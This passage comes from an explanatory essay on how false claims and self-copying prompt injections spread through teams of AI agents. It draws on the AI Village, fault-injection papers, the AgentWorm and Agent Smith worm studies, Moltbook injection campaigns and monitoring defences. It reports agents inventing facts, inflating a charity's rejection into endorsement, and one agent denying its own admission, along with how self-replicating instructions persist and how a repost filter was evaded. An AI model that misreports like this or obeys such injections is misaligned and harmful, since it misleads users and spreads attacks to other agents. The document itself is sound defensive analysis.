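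Sonnet's file relied on o3's request, which relied on nothing, so the program would have flagged the file as soon as Sonnet created it. Without this rule, the number of mentions can be very misleading. In this invented example, four agents are planning a conference, and agent A types a number into a draft plan because the form has a blank for it.

| Item | Writer | Text | Relies on | Outside sources |
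| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | "Hall seats 400" | nothing | none |
| 2 | B | "Catering for 400, the hall's capacity" | 1 | none |
| 3 | C | "Sell 400 tickets to fill the hall" | 1 | none |
| 4 | D | "Catering and ticketing both confirm 400 seats" | 2, 3 | none |
| 5 | B | "Hall capacity: 400 (confirmed)" | 4 | none |
| 6 | A | "400 seats, as several documents confirm" | 2, 4, 5 | none |

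Items 2 to 6 are five citations from four writers, all tracing back to item 1. By item 6, A's own guess has returned to it as an established fact. Suppose C now emails the hall's manager, who replies that the hall seats 250. The false number still has six mentions to the correct number's one, even though the manager's reply is the only independent source for either.

This kind of double counting can make an agent far too confident. Suppose an agent gives the figure of 400 a 20 per cent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4, and assumes that a document is three times as likely to mention 400 if the figure is true as if it is false. If it treats the five citations as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 five times and gets 243 to 4, or about 98 per cent. If it recognises that they all have one origin but still believes that origin is a real source, it multiplies only once and gets 3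 to 4, or 43 per cent. Once it learns that the origin was a guess to fill a blank, it should go back to 20 per cent.

The flag for missing sources would not catch every such case. In autumn 2025, agents in the Village built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and emailed charities about it. AI Village reports that Heifer International, the only charity to answer, sent two rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails until Opus 4.1 described the tool as something Heifer was "deploying globally". Opus had received one of the rejections itself, and its memory contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof, but the conflict apparently didn't affect what it wrote.

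This claim had an outside source, so O(x) would not have been empty, but the source didn't support the claim. To catch the error, a person or another model would have had to open the saved email and compare it with the claim, which takes more work than following links. The number of origins can also be too high if two outside sources copied a third. It is best to treat that number as an upper limit on independent support.

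### What might have ended the search

Reid and colleagues recommend periodically checking facts against something outside the system. The Village offers some evidence that this can work. In two cases, an agent caught an error with one look at the original source. Two days before the event, according to the timeline's summary, the agents believed that nobody had confirmed, until Claude Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses. In the other case, o3 announced that the public had voted to keep it as leader, but Sonnet 3.7 looked at the results and found that nine of the 13 votes were against it.

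The contact list was harder to check because there was no source to open. The agents searched for days, but they took each failure to mean that they had lost the list. A useful check needs a rule, set in advance, for how to interpret a failed search. Suppose the agents were 90 per cent sure that the list existed, and a thorough search would find an existing list 80 per cent of the time. After one failed search they should be 64 per cent sure, after two 26 per cent, and after three about 7 per cent. This assumes that the searches are independent, so looking three times in the same wrong folder counts as one search. A rule that suspended the task after three thorough searches would probably have saved most of the eight hours.

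Looking in the wrong place can also make an agent doubt something true. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of a later day in the Village, describes Sonnet 4.5 failing to find a comment that Opus claimed to have answered. Opus began to suspect it had hallucinated the comment. A minute later, Opus noted that the comment would have been on its own post, not on Sonnet's. If agents recorded where they looked as well as what they found, failed searches would be easier to judge.

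Even a good record doesn't help if agents can persuade each other to distrust it. During a game that Kozobarich describes, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in chat to being a saboteur, then denied having said it. Another agent produced timestamped logs of the message, but the denial was so confident that the group stopped trusting its records. Software that blocks unsupported items avoids this problem because it doesn't leave the decision to the agents' discussion.

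Another common recommendation is to mix models from different developers, which is expected to help because different models make different mistakes. The Village already had models from three developers, yet all four agents came to believe the list existed. Reid and colleagues call diversity a real but limited barrier. They cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A system that accepted any answer on which two models agreed would therefore accept a wrong answer in most cases where both were wrong.

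That result concerns models that answer separately, whereas the other agents in the Village heard about the list from o3. The outcome therefore depended on whether they would question a colleague's claim, and three differently trained models can all be too agreeable. Diversity looks slightly better in the case of the Heifer claim, where GPT-5 repeated the pattern in its emails but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful ones. However, one accurate agent did not stop the others, and seven emails are a small sample.

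Preventing agents from sharing information would have kept o3's claim from spreading, but it would also have blocked useful discoveries. In a gaming contest, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without the shared information, the agents stayed with whichever game they found first. It seems better to let agents share information but label each claim's status, so that when another agent saves an assumption, it is still marked as one.

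Better models will presumably make things up less often. By the end of 2025, Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 hallucinate resources such as a phone or a budget, which o3 had done. AI Digest removed o3 from the Village in late November 2025, more than five months after the event in the park. By then, o3 had repeatedly spread false information for months. Even after an agent is removed, its claims remain in the other agents' memories and still need to be quarantined or rolled back.

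## Experiments that plant an error in a team of agents

The search for the contact list happened once, so nobody can say how often a team of agents would adopt such an invention, or which arrangement of agents makes it more likely. Researchers can measure both by planting a chosen error in one agent and running the same team many times, a method engineers call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers have long used it on ordinary software because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

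An experiment on a team of agents usually goes like this:

1. The researchers run the team on tasks with known answers.
2. They put an error into one agent's instructions, plan, message or memory and run the tasks again.
3. They follow the error through the logs and count the agents that adopt it.
4. They check whether the final answer is wrong.

The third step is hard because an agent can quote a claim in order to reject it, or build on the claim without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a claim only if its output carries the claim forward or relies on it.

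### How far one false claim gets

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents, using teams of three or four. The planted error was a plausible but outdated notice, in the first agent's standing instructions, that a data source had moved. In five frameworks every agent had adopted the error by the end of the run, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89 per cent had. Several teams included a reviewer, but the reviewers didn't reliably stop the error.

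These figures are high partly because the notice was in an agent's standing instructions, which it has good reason to believe. The test therefore measures how an error spreads once one agent believes it. In a second test, the researchers inserted a false claim into an ordinary message. When stated plainly, the claim almost never affected the team's final product. The main exception was the framework MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 47 per cent of runs. But when the researchers added a phrase such as "verified by admin", or presented the claim as an urgent security fix, it affected the product in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five frameworks and in 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth, CrewAI.

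Those phrases imitate an attacker's, but agents can produce similar ones by accident. In the conference example from the previous section, an agent's guess about a hall came back to it marked "(confirmed)".

How far an error spreads also depends on which agent has it. Two of the frameworks use a supervisor that passes work to the other agents and collects their results. An error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, but an error planted in a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI, because a worker's error spreads only if the supervisor repeats it. An operator who can check only one agent's messages should probably check the supervisor's.

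Xie and colleagues describe the spread with two numbers. β is the chance that an agent adopts an error in the next round after reading it in one other agent's output, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. If an agent reads k others that all have the error, and each has a separate chance of passing it on, the agent adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k

To estimate β and δ, the researchers planted a meaningless codeword in teams of five. When all five agents read one another, β was 0.37, so an agent had a 37 per cent chance of adopting the codeword from one other agent, 60 per cent from two and 84 per cent from four.

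Early on, an agent with the error passes it to about 4 × 0.37 = 1.48 others per round, and with a δ of 0.025 it keeps the error for about 40 rounds. Multiplying these gives a reproduction number of about 59, although the team has only four other agents. The low δ isn't surprising for a codeword, which gives agents nothing to correct, but δ was also between 0 and 0.02 in logs of the tests with false claims.

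For other arrangements, Xie and colleagues replace the 4 in this calculation with the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its loops multiply a signal. The formula works badly for a one-way chain, where nothing returns to an earlier agent. Such a chain has a spectral radius of zero, so the formula predicts that an error will fade, but the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents in a chain of five. The chain was too short for the error to fade before it reached the end. Xie and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

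They also report that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at the second step of a run, the team had accumulated 1.0 "polluted rounds" of work containing the error, compared with 3.9 when they intervened at the sixth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure counts the faulty work done before the correction and so grows with any delay. Evidence on whether agents accept a late correction is still missing.

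### When a shared pool repairs the fault

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted a much wider range of faults. Eight of their fifteen types occur within one agent, such as a plan that calls for a nonexistent tool, a deleted requirement or an invented fact. The other seven occur between agents, including overlapping roles, contradictory instructions and messages that loop. They planted these faults by editing prompts, having GPT-5-mini rewrite an agent's output before other agents received it, or sending messages to the wrong agent or more than once.

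The experiments covered three systems, each run with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. In MetaGPT, agents with different roles work in a fixed sequence to write programs, and all of them share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges each answer and can send it back for correction. In Camel, two agents shop on a simulated website through dialogue with each other. The robustness score is the percentage of tasks a system still solves with a planted fault, counting only the tasks it solved without one.

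| Planted fault | MetaGPT, DeepSeek-V3 | MetaGPT, GPT-5 | Table-Critic, DeepSeek-V3 | Table-Critic, GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan nobody can carry out | 44% | 56% | over 89% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles given to one agent | 24% | 32% | 91% | 79% |
| An order to trust another agent, plus errors from that agent | 0% | 0% | 71% | 6% |

Table-Critic's loop of judging and correcting handles the first two faults well. In the last row, the stronger model does far worse because its judge usually obeyed the order to accept everything and so rarely started a correction, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the order and checked anyway. This doesn't show that weaker models make safer reviewers, since the more obedient model would presumably have done better if the judge had been told to check carefully.

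MetaGPT's shared pool helped it cope with missing information. When the researchers removed essential information from an agent's output, MetaGPT still solved over 90 per cent of the tasks because later agents could find the information elsewhere in the pool. Camel, which has no such pool, solved only about 67 per cent. But when the researchers planted false facts instead, MetaGPT's score fell to 23 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and 45 per cent with GPT-5.

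A missing fact is easy to restore if anyone else has a copy, but to correct a false one, an agent must first doubt it and then have something to compare it with. GPT-5 did better here because it compared what it received with the original task description, which was still in the pool. The agents in the AI Village could not do this with the contact list because there had never been an original. So a shared source can spread errors, but it can also repair them if it keeps the original material and agents go back to it.

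It is uncertain how much the pool helps, though. The three systems ran different tasks, and MetaGPT combines a shared pool with a rigid sequence of roles, so its scores reflect both. Camel solved only 33 to 38 per cent of its tasks without a fault, and each task ran once, so some of its apparent losses might also have occurred on a second attempt without a fault. Running MetaGPT with and without its pool on the same tasks would give a much better estimate.

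*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that arrangement matters. The researchers introduced mistakes into agents' responses in six systems on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent where one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the two other structures. Adding an agent to review messages and letting agents challenge each other's work together recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors.

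We can learn little from these studies about false notes in long-term memory, which probably kept the search in the AI Village going. MAS-FIRE's memory faults delete or shorten text but do not falsify it. The fault-injection tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can alter messages, model calls and tool calls, but not yet memory.

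### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may differ from the ones agents make themselves. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tracked unplanted errors through teams of three: a planner that proposes an answer, an executor that solves the task after reading the proposal, and a critic that reviews the result. Eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardised exams. Recording the answer at every stage showed where each error began and whether a later agent corrected it.

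He correctly concludes that most of the errors that survive to the end begin with the planner, but this doesn't show how many of the planner's errors the later agents fix. Readers can use his accuracy figures to compare the number of wrong answers at the start and the end.

| Model used as planner | Questions, all teams | Wrong first answers | Wrong final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1,346 | 403 | 235 |
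| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,019 | 308 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,019 | 190 | 199 |

(The last number would be 190 with a different accuracy that Barrak gives for one team in his text.)

When GPT-4o planned, the later agents repaired at least 168 of its 403 errors. They repaired at least 129 of 213 on exam questions, but the figures suggest a net repair of only 26 of 162 on logic questions. When Gemini planned, the later agents made no net improvement, either because they missed its errors or because they added as many as they fixed. Gemini was the most accurate of the three models on its own. A strong planner's errors are likely to be on hard questions, where a weaker reviewer will rarely know the right answer.

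*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that in networks with some faulty members, teams of language-model agents were more reliable than teams of traditional agents. This is another reason not to expect every error to spread.

To study ordinary failures more broadly, researchers often use MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It is based on 1,642 annotated runs in seven frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (2026), and sorts failures into 14 types. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises its three categories as faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles or no stopping condition; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and missing or incorrect checks of results.

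*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to its own agents, classifies 32.3 per cent of failures as misalignment between agents. This category includes failures that can ruin a task without spreading, such as an agent failing to ask for clarification, so the figure doesn't measure how many failures are cascades.

The figures for wrong checks, in which an agent approves faulty work, may be more useful. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong checks occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs but only 14 per cent of successful ones. For two other models, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent, and 94 and 50 per cent. Wrong checks were often present when a team failed, but teams sometimes succeeded despite them.

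MAST is also limited in scope because it comes from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinating program, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Some of its failure types don't arise when agents have separate contexts, and agents that work for different people and hold private information can fail in ways it doesn't list.

### Why the next agent accepts the error

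The simplest reason an error spreads is that agents usually take the text they receive as a starting point for their own work. A team would gain little from dividing up a task if every agent redid the previous agent's work, but relying on that work means a guess can become a premise at the first handoff. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that gave a confident probability although the evidence from the earlier stages had little substance. The later stages had not checked that evidence.

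Agents can also conform to an apparent majority. In another case from the same work, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority view disappeared. One case cannot show how common this is. But the formula for β suggests that additional sources would make an agent more likely to adopt a view even without any special tendency to conform, since an agent had an 84 per cent chance of adopting the codeword with four sources and a 37 per cent chance with one.

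Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would produce a match 33 per cent of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

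Correlated errors make voting less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

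When one agent in a team reviews another's wrong answer, it may trust the answer and adopt it. If it works the problem out itself, it may well make the same mistake. Either way, its agreement looks like confirmation.

### Checking claims at each handoff

Telling agents to be more careful doesn't help much. In Xie and colleagues' tests, asking each agent to review its own message before sending it kept the planted error out of the final product in only 32 per cent of runs. Meiklejohn (2026) argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that failures between agents are the hardest in MAST to fix, because rewriting the prompts doesn't solve them and the system's structure has to change.

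One structural change is to check messages as they pass between agents. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that does this without changing which agents communicate with each other. It splits each message into separate claims and records them in a lineage graph, which links each claim to others that support or contradict it. The graph is a form of provenance, like the records for stored files in the previous section, but it covers individual claims, and the software consults it before delivering a message.

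Suppose an agent that researches bridges sends this message to an agent that plans repairs: "The bridge opened in 1931, carries 12,000 vehicles a day and needs new bearings." The graph already contains two confirmed claims, that the bridge opened in 1931 and that it carries 7,000 vehicles a day.

| Claim | Compared with confirmed claims | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It opened in 1931 | Supported | Accepts the claim |
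| It carries 12,000 vehicles a day | Contradicted | Returns the message with the evidence and asks for a rewrite |
| It needs new bearings | Neither | Checks the claim or labels it as unverified |

The planning agent receives nothing until the first agent has corrected the traffic figure. The software limits the number of rewrites to prevent an endless exchange. After the last rewrite, a circuit breaker removes any claim that still contradicts the record and delivers the rest, with warnings on those that remain unverified.

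The setting determines what happens to uncertain claims. "Speed" delivers them with a label and doesn't investigate further. "Balanced" investigates those from influential agents, such as a supervisor or an agent that writes summaries. "Strict" investigates them all, using a collection of reference facts and another language model. In every setting, an unverified claim stays out of the confirmed part of the graph, however often agents repeat it.

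Xie and colleagues compared the three settings with self-review and two existing defences. AGrail blocks whole messages that it classifies as unsafe, and CFG checks whether control passes between agents along permitted routes. The averages cover three frameworks, and the last two columns count only runs that produced a usable product without the error.

| Defence | Free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
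| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| CFG | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Lineage, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The second column, which shows whether the team finished its work, is the one to compare, because a defence could keep out every error by stopping every message. AGrail and CFG do not look effective by that measure. The lineage layer does far better than the alternatives, and most of the gain comes with Speed, the setting that uses the fewest tokens. Going from Speed to Strict adds five percentage points and about 36,000 tokens per successful run.

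In a separate comparison, teams with no defence used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds but kept the error out in only 2 per cent of runs. Speed uses roughly three times as many tokens and takes about four times as long, while Strict uses nearly eight times as many tokens and takes about five times as long.

The same comparison tested the layer with parts removed. When the layer no longer split messages into claims, it kept the error out in 40 per cent of runs, and the results were very inconsistent. When it still checked the claims but no longer blocked or returned anything, it kept the error out in 3 per cent of runs, hardly better than no defence, although the team used almost 35,000 tokens. I think this is the most important result for anyone designing a circuit breaker, because it means detecting an error is nearly worthless unless the software also stops the message.

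The layer also seems to slow errors more than it eliminates them. In LangGraph, the Speed setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the average share of agents with the error at the end of a run fell from 80 to 18 per cent. But the fitted δ was zero, so by Xie and colleagues' formula an error would still grow at that β. The runs ended before it had spread far. An error would have much more time to spread in a team that worked for days, and nobody has tested the layer for that long.

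Its other weakness is that if a false claim gets into the confirmed part of the graph, the software will treat the truth as a contradiction and send it back. The small model that makes the first comparison wrongly passed 2.3 per cent of unsupported claims in a test, while GPT-4o-mini passed 20.5 per cent. Investigating uncertain claims also requires a reliable source. Xie and colleagues built their own collection of facts, which an operator may not be able to do for a new or changing subject. Because every run in the averages contained a planted claim, the averages don't show how often the layer would delay sound work.

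A simpler option is to make agents hand over their work in a fixed format that software validates. Barrak compared teams with and without such a handoff. On programming questions, the accuracy of a team of three Claude agents rose from 61 to 98 per cent with the handoff. On logic questions, the largest gain for any team was about four percentage points according to his table, but seven according to his text. He tested the format and the validation only together, so it is unclear which produced the gain.

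These teams cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the typical response time rose from about 2 seconds to between 20 and 25 seconds in the slower configurations. Gemini alone answered 99 per cent of the programming questions correctly, so for tasks like these an operator could avoid handoffs by using one good model.

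## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

A planted error spreads only if agents find it worth passing on, but an instruction can spread more reliably because it can include an order to repeat it. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to copy that same instruction into whatever the reader writes next. If an agent obeys, its next note will contain the instruction, and any agent that reads the note will receive the same order.

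This can happen because a language model receives everything as one stream of text, including its owner's instructions, a colleague's message and a paragraph from a web page. The model has to infer from wording and position which parts to act on. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this "prompt injection". For an instruction to copy itself, an agent must read it, follow it, and write it somewhere other agents will read.

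### An image that spread through a million simulated agents

The first demonstrations used simplified systems. One was Morris II, which *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes as a self-replicating prompt for email assistants. It worked by getting into the stored messages an assistant retrieves text from, and stopped working once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

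*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) used an image instead of text. In each round of the simulation, agents chatted in random pairs. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked its partner about it, and the partner then stored the image in its own album. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to pick it and would produce harmful text when they saw it. In a simulation with a million agents, almost all had produced harmful text before the 32nd round.

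To save computing time, the researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums. By their formula, starting from a single agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds. Runs with 256 agents started from a single agent. Written instructions infected no agents in the same setting.

### When the spread dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation that also applies to text. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. A chat creates a new carrier if the agent asking has the image, the agent answering doesn't, and the image takes hold. The first two conditions hold together with probability c(1 − c). If they do, the image takes hold with probability β. (This is a chance per chat, so it differs slightly from the β in the previous section.) There are half as many chats as agents, so each round adds βc(1 − c)/2 to the share. Each carrier also loses the image with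 probability γ per round, which subtracts γc. The share therefore changes at the rate

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc = c × [β(1 − c)/2 − γ]

The share rises when the expression in square brackets is positive and falls when it is negative. While any agent has the image, 1 − c is below 1, so the expression is less than β/2 − γ. If β is at most 2γ, the expression is therefore negative and the spread dies out. If β is greater than 2γ, a small share grows until the expression reaches zero, at c = 1 − 2γ/β.

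This is the same condition as a reproduction number of 1. While nearly all other agents are uninfected, a carrier infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds, so it infects m = β/(2γ) others on average.

In the following example, 100 of 10,000 agents start with the image and β is 0.6. The two cases differ only in how quickly agents recover.

| Round | Carriers if γ = 0.1 (m = 3) | Carriers if γ = 0.4 (m = 0.75) |
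| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 581 | 34 |
| 20 | 2,584 | 12 |
| 30 | 5,540 | 4 |
| 40 | 6,519 | 1 |

The number of carriers levels off at 6,667 when recovery is slow but falls towards zero when it is fast, even though the image is just as infectious.

Agents in the simulation recovered when new images pushed the infectious one out of their album, which held a fixed number of images and dropped the oldest first. In one test, cutting the album from ten images to two slowed the spread but didn't stop it. The share of agents producing harmful text in round 16 fell from 78 to 54 per cent. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that keeps β at or below 2γ.

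If agents never recover, the recovery rate γ is zero, and any transmission rate β above zero eventually infects every agent. This case matters because many agents now keep their instructions in files that nothing clears automatically.

### A test on software that people use

Zhang and colleagues tested self-copying text on an unmodified version of OpenClaw, the framework behind Ash and Flux. An OpenClaw agent loads a file of standing instructions whenever a session starts. The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network and counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the text in that file, carried out the text's command after a restart, and passed the text on while answering an unrelated request. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of trials.

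| Model | Saved the text | Carried out the command | Passed the text on | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi-K2.5 resisted best, but it passed the text on more often than it carried out the command. An agent can spread an instruction that it refuses to carry out fully, and a monitor that only looks for harmful commands would miss this spread. The figures also depend on the number of attempts, with Kimi's overall rate rising from 22 per cent after one to 40 per cent after up to three.

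No agent removed the text by itself. In 90 further trials, the text was still in the file after five restarts. In the equation, γ was zero unless somebody outside the agent intervened.

How far the text travelled depended on how agents shared it. When they passed it on in their own messages, each hop succeeded 74 per cent of the time, and chains averaged 3.0 hops out of a maximum of five. The models reworded the text as they passed it on, turning a coordinator's directive into a colleague's suggestion. (In the AI Village, by contrast, retelling made claims firmer.) The wording couldn't drift when agents shared a fixed web address or recommended an add-on, and hops succeeded 86 per cent of the time for web addresses and 96 per cent for add-ons.

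Add-ons were also the most effective route overall, at 82 per cent. People do upload malicious ones. Fortune (2026) describes a report by OpenSourceMalware that found 14 fake add-ons on OpenClaw's marketplace within days, one of which reached the front page. They infected users' computers, but that isn't evidence that any of them copied itself from agent to agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences on four of the models:

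- Written warnings in the agent's own files lowered the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent at best. The agent read the warning and the harmful text in the same file and often followed the more specific of the two.
- Blocking shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) prevented every harmful command from running. But agents still saved the text in 75 per cent of trials and passed it on in 70 per cent.
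- A sandbox, which confines the agent's changes to a temporary copy of its files, stopped the attack completely because the text never reached the real file.

The sandbox raises γ to 1 at the end of each session. It would presumably also discard changes the owner wanted to keep, which may be one reason it is unpopular. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configurations the researchers found on GitHub enabled it.

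The researchers also projected the spread among 40,000 agents that each met five others per cycle. Even if operators cleaned half the infected agents in every cycle, between 37 and 58 per cent would stay infected, depending on the model. With one contact per cycle, the same cleaning would end the spread. The projection is too low in one respect, because it used the rate for all three steps, although an agent can spread the instructions without carrying out the command. It is probably too high in other respects, because it assumes that every agent is equally easy to reach. The researchers also expect slower spread on real channels, where other messages compete for the agent's attention and people may notice.

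### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. Agents post, comment and vote there much as people do on Reddit. The site's setup file contains an instruction for agents to check in every 30 minutes, so they regularly read text that strangers have written.

Attempts to exploit this began almost immediately. Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts over 72 hours, from 28 to 31 January, for their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, and found that 506 of them (2.6 per cent) contained instructions aimed at other agents. One account, "thehackerman", wrote 60 posts asking agents to upvote and follow, and 59 of these were duplicates. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that somebody had instructed the most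 prolific manipulators to behave this way.

Other counts differ a lot. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a student paper by Keane (2026), found injections in 10.07 per cent of 137,014 items. Injections are hard to separate from ordinary posts, which also tell readers to do things. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Manik in which 18.4 per cent of posts contained language meant to induce action, so a filter that blocked all such language would remove nearly a fifth of the site's posts.

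These counts can show that somebody tried to manipulate agents, and perhaps that trying took little effort, but they don't measure whether the agents obeyed. Simula's abstract for the risk report nevertheless calls the manipulation techniques "both effective and scalable". Upvotes don't show that the techniques worked either, since Riegler and Gautam could not rule out vote manipulation.

The best evidence that agents acted comes from Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Zenity, a security company with an interest in the result, published posts designed to make agents visit a harmless page that logged their internet addresses. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 addresses. Zenity had first tested drafts on its own agents, which largely ignored simple injections but responded to posts about topics such as agent configuration.

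Counting addresses doesn't give a reliable count of agents, because several agents can share an address and one agent can appear under several. Zenity refers to more than 1,000 agents in its results but to "hundreds" in its conclusion. Opening a link also shows little obedience, because agents often open links just to read them. Under the stricter test used in the experiments in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), visiting a web page would not count as complying. The agent must take an action that changes something and includes a detail supplied by the attacker, such as an account number.

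There is even less evidence about copying. Zenity reports that some agents republished variations of its posts, and it links to three examples, but it doesn't count the copies or report whether other agents acted on them. Without such data, nobody can estimate m for Moltbook. Zenity Labs' earlier article, *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, describes attempted cryptocurrency thefts, but the company had not verified whether they succeeded. Some agents recognised these attempts and posted warnings in the comments.

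The site's design probably limited the spread. New posts stayed visible for about five to ten minutes before newer ones buried them, so an agent that checks the newest posts every 30 minutes would see a given post between a sixth and a third of the time. Many of the newer posts were cryptocurrency spam, which may have protected agents from other unwanted posts. But a few posts stayed at the top of the "Hot" page for more than 17 days and agents fetched them repeatedly, so an instruction in one of them would have reached far more agents.

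### Duplicate posts as a warning sign

Text that copies itself should leave many similar posts, so counting duplicates is an obvious way to look for it. Riegler and Gautam recommend flagging any account that posts the same content more than three times. If the flag also suspended the account, this rule would have stopped "thehackerman" after four posts and prevented the other 56.

Moltbook already had a rule against reposting identical text when Zenity ran its campaign. It suspended a Zenity account for 24 hours for breaking the rule, and imposed a week's suspension for a further offence. Zenity got around this circuit breaker by varying the text and using several accounts.

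*Behind the Prompt* (2026) analysed 370,737 posts from the site's first 12 days and found that 32.9 per cent, about 122,000, were duplicates in both title and body. Either the rule wasn't yet in force or it missed many of them. Treating each duplicate as a possible infection would produce far more alarms than anyone could check.

A more useful signal is the number of different accounts that post the same text after they have had a chance to read it. One account repeating itself 59 times is spam and provides no information about m. If 59 accounts each repeat a post once, that might be a cascade, or the accounts might all belong to one person. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one operator can cheaply run fleets of agents and deny owning them.

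Exact matching also misses text that models reword, as they did in Zhang, Wei and colleagues' tests. But text that spreads through a web address or an add-on has to keep that address or name. A monitor could count how many new accounts per hour recommend the same address or add-on, whatever they write around it. Popular, harmless links would also trigger this alarm, as would agents that quote a malicious link to warn others, so somebody would have to open the link before blocking it.

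### Monitors that look at who talks to whom

Duplicate counts ignore the connections between agents. A different kind of monitor treats the agents as the nodes of a graph and their messages as the links between them, and looks for nodes that behave abnormally. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built one that works as follows:

1. After each round of conversation, a small language model turns every agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
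2. A graph neural network, a program that learns from connected data, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages.
3. It calculates the probability that each agent is under attack.
4. The software removes the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so that others don't read that agent in the next round.

The combination in step 2 is useful because a message that looks normal by itself may look strange next to the messages it answers. The researchers trained the monitor on labelled conversations in which they had chosen which agents were attackers. Some attackers were told to persuade other agents of wrong answers, while others had false memories or received harmful instructions through a tool.

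Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on teams of eight agents and tested it on teams of up to 80. They measured the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful responses after three rounds.

| Agents in the team | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

These are large improvements, but cutting links didn't always help. When the attack came through a tool and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of misbehaving agents was three to eight percentage points higher with the monitor in all four network shapes tested. Some other figures are hard to interpret because they include ordinary mistakes. On one set of common-sense questions, 29 per cent of GPT-4o-mini agents were wrong before they exchanged any messages.

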